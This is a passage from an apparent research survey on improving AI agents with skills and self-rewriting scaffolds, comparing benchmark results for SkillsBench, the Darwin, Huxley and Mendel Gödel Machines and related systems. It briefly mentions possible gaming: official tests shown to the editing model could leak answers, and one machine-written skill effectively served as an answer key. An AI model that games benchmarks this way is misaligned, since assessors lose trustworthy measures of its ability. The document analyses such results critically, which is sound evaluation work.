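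The strongest evidence that skills can help comes from skills written by people. Li and colleagues tested such skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Contributors took the skills from public collections or their own professional experience, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. Each agent attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and automatic tests checked whether each attempt succeeded.

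Skills raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. In one task, agents had to use river data to find places at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised their own statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with a skill that identified the standard method used by the US Geological Survey and the functions that carry it out. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), perhaps because models already know more of the usual procedures in those two fields.

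Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7. Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for instance by leading the agent to use a complicated method when a simple one would have worked.

The 16.6-point average probably overstates how much skills help in ordinary work. Li and colleagues left out tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they selected skills from the top quarter by quality. They also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the skills fit the tasks too closely. For a task about counting flood days, three skills together supplied the data source, the flood thresholds and the code to count them.

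Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The results in the table are for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | – |
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
| The task's own skills, agent chooses | 51.2% | 15.8 points |
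| The task's own skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 8.1 points |
| Agent searches the whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% | 4.7 points |
| Agent searches the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4% | 3.0 points |

About three-quarters of the gain disappeared when the agent had to find the right skills itself, partly because the search placed only about two-thirds of them in its top five results. But even when the agent was given only the right skills, it loaded all of them in just 49% of runs. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with general skills from the collection than with no skills.

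### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills for the SkillsBench tasks. In one session, the agent received the task, a guide to writing skills, and instructions not to solve the task. It then attempted the task in a second session with a fresh context, using only those skills. All three agents did worse than with no skills.

| Agent | No skills | Human-written skills | Own skills |
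|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

The first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, reported a loss of only about 1.3 points. The models, some of the tasks and the procedure have changed since then. Originally, the agent wrote down what it thought it needed to know and went straight on to the task. Now it does the task in a second session, where it has to find and understand the skills without anything else it worked out in the first. In *SKILLAXE*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) used the original prompt to write skills for 77 of the tasks, and the average score barely changed, from 24.9% without skills to 25.8% with them. The larger loss is therefore probably due more to the new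 procedure than to agents becoming worse at writing skills.

Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to see what went wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. That explains why the skills didn't help, but not why scores would drop by 11 points. Missing runs could account for 1 to 3 points if they counted as failures, and the rest of the loss with these two agents is unexplained.

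Claude Code sometimes used up its run writing skills. In one task, it produced a correct 3D model while writing the skill but left the file in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task. In another, it confidently wrote in the skill that some measurements were in millimetres, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres, so this was not a clear-cut failure. The clearest success came from a skill that was effectively an answer key, listing the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing.

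The agents in this experiment wrote their skills before trying the task, so the result provides little evidence about learning from experience. It does suggest that a model can't reliably improve its performance by writing out what it learned in training.

Giving a model source material to write skills from doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write skills from code repositories and long documents, using five different methods. Another model then used the skills on 187 tasks, with three attempts at each. It solved 13.8% of the code tasks without skills and 10.8% to 14.4% with them, depending on the method. On the document tasks, it solved 23.4% without skills and 21.4% to 25.0% with them. The best combination of model and method reached 31.2% on the document tasks, but that figure is probably inflated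 because it was picked as the highest of 30.

Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark by writing a reference skill for each task and repeatedly revising it using results from test cases. They kept only tasks that could be solved with such a skill. The methods being compared, however, had no test results to learn from.

### Two cases where machine-written skills helped

Gautam and colleagues built SkillAxe, which improves skills without official test results. It runs an agent with and without a skill and has a model compare the two outputs. It also checks whether the skill's description fits the right tasks, whether the agent followed the instructions, and whether the skill covers different ways of solving the task. The model then rewrites the skill.

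Gautam and colleagues built a skill library from 200 spreadsheet tasks and tested it on 50 others. An Excel agent with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 8 of the test tasks (16%) without skills and 26 (52%) with the library, which SkillAxe had reduced to 22 skills. The agent also solved 52% with an unrefined library of 69 skills. The smaller library is useful because it keeps the same accuracy, but the rise from 16% to 52% does not measure that benefit.

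The contents of the skills may not have produced the whole gain. The agent used skills from the unrefined library only 20% of the time. If that means 10 of the 50 tasks, using them can't explain all 18 additional successes. The list of skill names and descriptions, which the agent always saw, may have helped by itself. Because the starting score was low, it is also unclear how much a few general instructions about Excel would have raised it.

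SkillAxe's gain on SkillsBench depends on the measure used. Refining machine-written skills raised the success rate from 32.5% to 41.6%, compared with 51.9% for human-written skills, but this rate counts some partly correct results as successes. The average score, which gives partial credit, rose only from 25.8% to 27.3%, compared with 46.0% for human-written skills.

Liu and colleagues tested public skills on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks such as programming and managing computer systems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.7% of the tasks without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in a public collection, and 65.5% when it first adapted those skills to the task. To adapt them, it attempted the task, judged its own solution without seeing the official tests, and combined the useful parts of several skills into a new one.

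The adapted skills thus came with an extra attempt at the same task, and no control gave the plain agent one too. When the agent improved the skills without seeing the task, it scored 63.3%. Of the 7.8-point gain, 3.7 points came with finding public skills, 1.9 with general improvements to them, and 2.2 with adapting them to the task. Each of these gains amounts to only two or three tasks, but Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 also gained from the whole procedure, by 9.6 and 4.4 points.

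Adapting skills did not make up for missing knowledge. On SkillsBench, when the collection lacked the tasks' own skills, adapting the skills it did have changed Claude's score from 38.4% to 37.9%.

### Altered and combined tasks

An agent that has learned a procedure should be able to use it when the task looks different. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 groups of six related tasks. The agent practised on the first three tasks in each group. After an attempt, the model was called separately with a summary of what happened and detailed test results, and could write or revise a skill. The skill library was then frozen, and the agent attempted the other three tasks. One hid the familiar problem inside a broader request, one offered a tempting but wrong shortcut, and one required several skills together.

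Across ten models, the agents solved an average of 34.7% of these altered tasks without skills. They did 2.56 points worse when they revised skills only after failures, and 0.44 points better when they updated skills after every practice task, which is about four more successes in 900 attempts. The skills did help on the original practice tasks, where agents that revised them only after failures had a success rate about 4 points higher on a second run than agents without skills.

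Claude Opus 4.6's skills raised its score on the practice tasks from 38.9% to 48.9%, but its score on the altered tasks fell from 37.8% to 32.2%. Averaged over all ten models, scores fell most on tasks with a tempting shortcut, by about 5 points when agents revised skills after failures. A skill that has worked before may make an agent less likely to notice that a task has changed.

Lei and colleagues got better results by giving agents summaries of their earlier attempts instead of skills. Agents with summaries solved 37.6% of the altered tasks, about 3 percentage points more than agents with no memory. Converting an attempt into a skill seems to remove details that would have been useful later. Adding more files to the library did not solve this and lowered some models' scores.

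*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on three models, giving them 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and healthcare. The agents received feedback after each task and could add to their skills. For each model and field, the study compared an agent that accumulated experience with one that started afresh on every task. The agent with accumulated experience did better in 13 of the 15 comparisons when all tasks were counted, and in 14 when only tasks where both agents produced a valid answer were counted.

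Guan and colleagues then tested whether the skills were responsible. In three fields, they let two of the models keep their earlier tasks and feedback in context without writing any skills. Agents that started afresh scored 46.5% on average, compared with 56.9% for those with the earlier context and 56.8% for those with skills. Experience raised scores by about 10 points, but turning it into skills added nothing further on average.

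Some of those 10 points may come from learning how the benchmark wants answers written. GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions that required an exact answer, but only from 40% to 52% on open-ended questions. Skills did help on some tasks that required a fixed procedure or a precise format. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, the researchers said that in preliminary tests, searching for past attempts worked less well than keeping the whole context. Lei and colleagues may have had more success with past attempts because their agents received only attempts from the same group of tasks.

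### What separates the gains from the losses

The table compares the main results for machine-written or machine-adapted skills.

| Study | What the skill writer could learn from | Test tasks | Success without → with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memento-Skills*, Humanity's Last Exam | Attempts judged against reference answers | New questions in the same subjects | 17.9% → 38.7% |
| Gautam and colleagues, spreadsheets | Other spreadsheet tasks, no official test results | New spreadsheet tasks | 16.0% → 52.0% |
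| Liu and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Public skills and a trial attempt | The same task | 57.7% → 65.5% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | The task description and files | The same task | 46.8% → 35.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, code tasks | Source code, no test results | Tasks based on that code | 13.8% → 10.8–14.4% |
| Lei and colleagues, average of ten models | Attempts with detailed test results | Deliberately altered tasks | 34.7% → 32.1–35.1% |

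Feedback from official tests doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The spreadsheet libraries helped without such feedback, while the agents in SkillEvolBench received it and gained almost nothing. Reliable feedback can help an agent get a skill working on the task where it wrote the skill, but the agent can't tell from that feedback which parts of the skill will matter on other tasks.

A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain either. The two largest gains began at 16% and 18%, but the agent in Zhou and colleagues' study started at 14% and gained nothing. The starting score still matters when interpreting a gain, because a better scaffold might have prevented some of the failures that skills fix. Gautam and colleagues found that SkillAxe's skills helped on SkillsBench mainly by getting agents to produce a result at all. The share of tasks with a usable result rose from 46.7% to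 72.7%, while the pass rate among those results was 57.1% both with and without the skills. If a better scaffold had prevented many of the same failures, the gain over the assessed level would be smaller.

Similarity between tasks fits the results better. Spreadsheet tasks share a program and many pitfalls, such as formulas that don't recalculate. The test questions from Humanity's Last Exam covered the same subjects as the training questions, while GAIA's questions had little in common and most learned skills went unused. When Lei and colleagues deliberately changed the tasks, the gains disappeared.

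A skill also has to contain something the model doesn't already know or do reliably, and the agent has to find the skill. Human-written skills often add such knowledge, which may be why they helped so much on SkillsBench. Agents can find the right skill more easily in a small, well-chosen set than in a collection of 34,000.

Human-written skills may matter more to an assessor than agent-written ones, because people can use them without waiting for an agent to gain experience. On the seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, human-written skills raised the average success rate from 29.5% to 48.4%. If the assessor's best scaffold lacked comparable skills, much of that difference could remain in the elicitation gap.

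## Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A change to the scaffold's code takes effect on every task, whereas a skill helps only if the agent decides to open it, which it often doesn't. Software development is the obvious place to try self-modification, because a scaffold is a program and a coding agent can edit it like any other. The reported gains are large, but most start from very simple scaffolds. Where earlier results exist for the same model in a good hand-written scaffold, the self-modified agent usually performed about as well.

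### From proofs to tests

The idea is older than language models. *Goedel Machines* describes a program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, that works on its tasks while searching for a proof that rewriting some of its own code would increase its expected reward. When it finds a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may change any part of the program, including the proof search. Schmidhuber showed that such rewrites are globally optimal. However, the machine cannot use an improvement that it cannot prove, and the logician Kurt Gödel, after whom it is named, showed that some true statements have no proof.

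Nobody knows how to prove that a change will improve an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect of adding a code-search tool, for example, depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, and that a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the agent in another. A proof would have to derive how a huge neural network will behave on tasks that nobody has written yet. Current systems instead make the change, run the new version on a benchmark and use the score to decide what to do next. The score can't guarantee that the change is an improvement, because it is noisy and covers only the benchmark's tasks.

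Automatic tests make it practical for coding agents to rewrite their own scaffolds. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to judge the results and remove the bad ones. A coding benchmark scores each version of an agent with unit tests, so it can do this without a person.

Two other systems use tests in this way. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), a language model rewrites a program that improves other programs, and the system judges each version by the programs it produces. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) solves coding tasks and edits its own code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

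### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one. In the SWE-bench experiment, this first agent used the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one that ran shell commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that any improvement would show clearly. The run then produced 80 new agents.

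To make a new agent, the system first picks a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the chance of being picked is proportional to this weight. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the system has rarely used. With no children, an agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5 and one that scores 20% has 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once it has nine children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely. No working agent's chance ever falls to zero, apart from one with a perfect score. This matters because a change that lowers the score at first may turn out to be useful later. The lineage that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two such dips.

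A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request, which the parent implements in a copy of its own code.

The o1 model's input also includes the benchmark's official tests for the failed task, which the agent has no access to while it works, so answers could leak. The instructions forbid improvements aimed at a single issue or repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and the modified agents. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain, but the method needs tasks that already have good tests.

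Testing every agent thoroughly would cost too much, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The system starts with 10 tasks, mainly to check whether the new agent can still edit code. An agent that passes attempts another 50. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. Agents that can no longer edit code never enter the archive. Only 51% of the new agents passed this check on SWE-bench.

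### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues report that the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The system gave itself a new editor that could show selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. It also changed its workflow to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model choose the best result. These workflow changes use more computation per task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. Some of the 30 points may therefore come from extra attempts, which an assessor could have added by hand.

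The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, a bad edit carries over to everything that follows, and the system made almost no progress. The two middle versions achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary about as much, their lower Polyglot scores are unlikely to be due to chance. There is less evidence of how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench,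 where each run cost thousands of dollars.

In the Polyglot experiment, which used o3-mini to solve the tasks, the gain was smaller on a larger test. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, a gain of 24 points, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, a gain of 16.5 points. The first agent scored almost the same on both tests, but the agent chosen as the best scored about 7 points lower on the full benchmark, which is the pattern selection inflation produces.

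The full benchmark still includes the 50 tasks used in the search. If the best agent again solved 19 of those, the other 50 of its 69 successes would have come from the remaining 175 tasks, a success rate of 29%. The first agent would have solved about 14% of those 175. The gain on tasks not used in the search would therefore be about 14 points, a little over half the gain on the small test.

### The same model in a hand-written scaffold

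Anthropic had already tested the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold its engineers wrote by hand, which consisted of a prompt, a tool for shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The model solved 49% of the tasks. The self-modified agent solved 50%, which was 30 points above its starting score but only about 1 point above Anthropic's result.

The two tests used different sets of tasks, 500 for Anthropic's and at most 200 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the true difference could easily be a few points in either direction, but it is very unlikely to be near 30 points.

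Anthropic's scaffold had the same two kinds of tool as the agent that scored 20%, but Anthropic's engineers had refined the details. They tried several ways for the model to specify an edit and found that replacing one piece of text with another was the most reliable. Their tool makes the replacement only if the old text appears exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error message so the model can try again. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent had to write out the whole file for every edit. Anthropic's scaffold therefore already had one of the most important features that the Darwin Gödel Machine invented. The agent's finding it without a person's help is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the model could do much more than Anthropic had measured.

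The finished scaffold produced an even larger gain with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the self-modified one solved 59.5%, a gain of 40.5 points. Anthropic reported a score of 62.3% when it released the model in February 2025. The self-modified agent's score is about 3 points lower, a difference within the noise.

The starting scores also suggest that the first agent's scaffold was limiting all three models. The agent scored 20.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.0% with o3-mini, although these models differ much more on other tests.

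The other transfer results are mixed. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the one developed on Polyglot itself. In the other direction, the Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues moved the Polyglot scaffold from o3-mini to Claude, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three more tasks out of 225 in each case. A difference that small could easily be chance, though they take it as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The Polyglot run seems to have mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had with the starting scaffold and Claude did not. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score by more than the run had.

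The assessed level isn't fixed either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research organisation runs this benchmark, reports that Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and that scores rose significantly when it retested key models. An assessor can therefore close part of the gap with ordinary engineering. Epoch now labels the benchmark flawed and has estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors, which is another reason not to read much into a difference of one or two points.

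### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often wrong. The scores that earlier systems used to choose parent agents correlated only weakly with how well their descendants did, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.44.

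Their system chooses parents by the results of whole families. It adds up the test successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, and estimates the agent's promise as

successes in the family / (successes + failures in the family)

The Huxley-Gödel Machine usually edits the agent whose family, meaning the agent and its descendants, has the highest success rate. In an invented example, agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 each, while agent B solves 24 and its children solve 32 and 34. A's family succeeds on 70 of 180 attempts (39%) and B's on 90 (50%), so it would usually edit B, although A itself has the better score. A family's success rate correlated with the descendants' later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

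The system tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a new agent that keeps failing. It picks the next parent and the next agent to test by drawing random values from Beta distributions, much as BEAM does for memories. At the end, it returns the agent with the best cautious estimate, so it is less likely to pick one that was lucky on a few tasks.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system given each family's true promise could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system has only estimates of that promise, so the theorem gives a reason to measure families but does not guarantee that any particular edit helps.

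On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3%) and SICA 30 (50.0%). SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The differences in score are small enough that the ranking could be due to chance. The saving in computation is clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

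Wang and colleagues also optimised an agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. If the 60-task comparison used that model too, its best agent scored slightly below the 59.8% that GPT-5 mini achieves on the full benchmark with the 100-line Mini-SWE-agent. The results on a different set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite, are more convincing. The agent optimised with GPT-5 mini did better there than SWE-agent, a well-known hand-written scaffold, when both used GPT-5 mini. With the larger GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked human-built agents.

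### Comparing failures before editing

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change what the agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems show it one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents from different families at the same task. If an agent fails one task that requires searching and testing and another that requires searching and reading documentation, the search step is the likely cause. If an agent from another family solved the same task, the failing agent can look for what the other did differently. The system has already run these attempts, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

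With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 test runs each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel version raised it to 78.3%. The two differ by three tasks. On a similar number of Polyglot tasks, the Huxley version raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel version raised it to 93.2%. The Mendel agent then scored 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark, so its gain didn't shrink as the Darwin Gödel Machine's had.

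Liu and colleagues also tested the scaffold developed on Polyglot, unchanged, on two other benchmarks. It raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The Huxley version's scaffold scored 13.3% on Pro and 43.3% on Multilingual. This is fairly good evidence that some of the changes made on Polyglot are useful for programming in general.

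It is less clear that the new comparisons caused the improvement. The system scored 74.6% on Polyglot with one of the two types alone and 79.7% with the other, about the same as the Huxley version, which has neither. Either the two types work much better together than separately, or the full system had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited their number of runs.

They compare their Qwen agent with its own starting scaffold and with the Huxley version, so the results show a gain over the starting scaffold but not over a baseline of known quality. Another transfer test suggests that these two gains could differ greatly. Moving the SWE-bench scaffold to DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised that model's score from 45.0% to 75.0%. But with the starting scaffold, this stronger model had scored 23 points lower than the small Qwen model, so that scaffold evidently suited it badly, and much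 of the 30-point gain probably came from fixing the mismatch.

### Tools written during the task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skips the long search. Its agent starts as Mini-SWE-agent and writes tools for itself while it works on a task. After every step, a short message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. In one case, the agent had to fix library software that reads catalogue records in a binary format, so it wrote a script to display them as readable text. The agent discards its tools when the task ends, so an assessor can measure the whole gain, as with Reflexion.

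On the full SWE-bench Verified, the score rose with all four models tested: from 59.8% to 63.0% with GPT-5 mini, from 65.0% to 68.4% with GPT-5, from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. The cost per task hardly changed except with Claude, where it rose from $0.56 to $0.68. With the much weaker GPT-5 nano, the score fell from 44% to 14% on a 50-task subset, because the model didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

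The same 50-task subset exaggerated the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose by 14 points there, from 62% to 76%, but by only 4.8 points on all 500 tasks. The gains differ mainly because the plain agent did unusually badly on the subset, while the final scores were nearly the same.

Without any search beforehand, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of the 60 tasks that Wang and colleagues had used, five tasks more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has almost 7,000 lines of hand-written code. This suggests that a good model with a simple scaffold and a reminder to build tools needs little of what the long searches produce.

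The table compares each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified with the best score that someone else had reported for the same model. We assume that the Huxley-Gödel Machine used GPT-5 mini.

| Agent and model | Start → end | Same model in another scaffold | Gain over start | Gain over other scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 50.0% | 49% (Anthropic) | 30.0 points | 1 point |
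| Same scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% → 59.5% | 62.3% (Anthropic) | 40.5 points | −3 points |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, GPT-5 mini | – → 56.7% | 59.8% (Mini-SWE-agent) | – | −3 points |
| Live-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 59.8% → 63.0% | 59.8% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 3.2 points | 3 points |
| Live-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% → 75.4% | 77.2% (Anthropic) | 4.8 points | −2 points |

Gains over the starting scaffold range from 3 to 40 points, while gains over the other scaffold are all within about 3 points of zero. The first column of gains mostly reflects how good the starting scaffold was.

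### Twelve runs on held-out tasks

Most of these experiments report one run, or a few, and score the winner at least partly on tasks that helped select it. Darzi and colleagues avoided both problems in October 2026. They repeated every search twelve times, using some of each benchmark's tasks to guide the search and holding out the rest for the final score. They held out 145 tasks for Polyglot and 100 for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval.

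The starting scaffold writes a solution, runs unit tests and retries once. The new method predicts how good an edit will be before testing it. Each run first tests 96 edits on 16 tasks and fits a simple formula to the results, based on the parent scaffold's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. In each of the next 24 rounds, the model proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score. The Huxley-Gödel method had the same total number of test runs.

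| Model and benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best of the first 96 edits | Huxley-Gödel method | Prediction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |

This is the clearest evidence that scaffold edits can help on new tasks from the same benchmark. With Claude, the prediction method gained 7.8 points on Polyglot and 4.3 on HumanEval+. Individual runs varied by 2 to 4 points around their average, so with twelve runs, chance is unlikely to explain either gain. The prediction method's advantage over the Huxley-Gödel method is less certain. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.7.

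The held-out gains are much smaller than the 30 or 40 points in the most widely quoted results, even though this starting scaffold was also very simple. The experiment measured the gains against that starting scaffold and didn't compare them with the best scaffold for either model.

The second column of scores shows how much a shallow search can achieve. All of the first 96 edits changed either the starting scaffold or one of its direct children, so they built very little on earlier improvements. With Claude, picking the best of them gave 3.2 of the 7.8 points on Polyglot and 2.8 of the 4.3 on HumanEval+. A better choice among the same edits might have given more, since 16 tasks give only a very rough measure of which edit is best.

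### Whether the improver gets better

An agent that gets better at improving itself could in principle speed up its own progress. Finding a better scaffold doesn't show that this has happened, because an agent whose editing ability stays fixed can find one too. In one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the first agent made every edit, and the score still rose from 20% to 39%.

A direct test would have an agent from the start of a run and one from the end edit the same fresh scaffold many times with the same budget, then compare the results on held-out tasks. The comparison between 39% and 50% is fairly close to this test. When agents edited themselves, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made all the edits, which suggests that the later agents were better at modifying their own code.

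But the fixed editor had to overwrite whole files for all 80 rounds, while the self-modifying agents could use better editing tools as soon as they built them. These tools did make the agents better at improving themselves, but that gain may happen only once. Much of the fixed editor's disadvantage might have disappeared if it had started with Anthropic's text-replacement tool. The version that always edited the best agent so far also modified itself but scored only 39.7%, so self-modification added little without a varied archive. The comparison is also uneven because the full system cost about $22,000 and the fixed editor about $10,000.

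Much of the improvement process in the Darwin Gödel Machine also stays fixed. The agents cannot change how the system picks parents or manages the archive, and o1 decides what to improve. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but puts the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes the edits into one program, and the system can rewrite all of it. This should matter most outside programming. A coding agent that gets better at its tasks may also get better at editing its own code, but there is no reason to expect that of an agent that gets better at marking essays. Because the system can rewrite the agent that makes the edits, it can work on editing separately.

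*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) compared a fixed improvement strategy with one that the system could rewrite. A frozen DeepSeek-V4-Flash played text-based games and rewrote the scaffold it played with. In one condition, it also rewrote the strategy for choosing and testing those changes. The code for rewriting the strategy never changed. The scores are average progress through the games.

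| Game | Starting scaffold | Fixed strategy | Rewritable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Crafter | 11.6% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| TextWorld | 40.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% |
| MiniHack | 0.8% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| BabaIsAI BreakStop, held-out tasks | 3.3% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| BabaIsAI GoTo, held-out tasks | 18.2% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| BabaIsAI Make, held-out tasks | 0.0% | 33.8% | 36.3% |

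The first four games used the same tasks to improve the scaffold and later to test it, though the tests had new random starting positions. The rewritable strategy did better in all four, by 4 to 19 points. Zhou followed a single line of edits instead of repeating the search many times, so luck may account for some of the difference. Rewriting the strategy also takes extra calls to the model.

On held-out tasks, the two conditions were about equal. That isn't strong evidence against the rewritable strategy, because both versions scored near the maximum on BreakStop and GoTo, leaving little room for a difference. Only Make was hard enough to separate them, and the gap there was 2.5 points, far less than the variation between tasks.

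The changes to the strategy were mostly written principles drawn from edits that had worked. In Crafter, for example, the system found that it helped to show the model its inventory and the rewards it had earned, and it added this idea to the strategy for use in later rounds. The strategy in effect served as a memory for the improver. Progress still didn't accelerate. The largest gain usually came in the first of the five rounds, and in Crafter the score fell in the last one.

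## Program databases searched by evolution around a frozen model

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and edits the promising ones. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do the same with candidate solutions to a single problem, and have set records in mathematics and improved some of Google's software. It is less clear how much the evolutionary search contributes, because a frozen model that just writes many programs for the same money often does about as well.

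### The loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user provides an evaluator and a program with one function left to improve. For example, the program might build a set of points by repeatedly adding the allowed point with the highest priority, while the model writes only the function that assigns priorities.

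In each round, the scaffold draws two versions of this function from the archive and puts them in the prompt, the worse one first. It then adds the header of a third version, and the frozen model writes the rest. The evaluator runs the resulting program. If it crashes or gives an invalid answer, the scaffold discards it. Otherwise, the scaffold adds it to the archive with its score.

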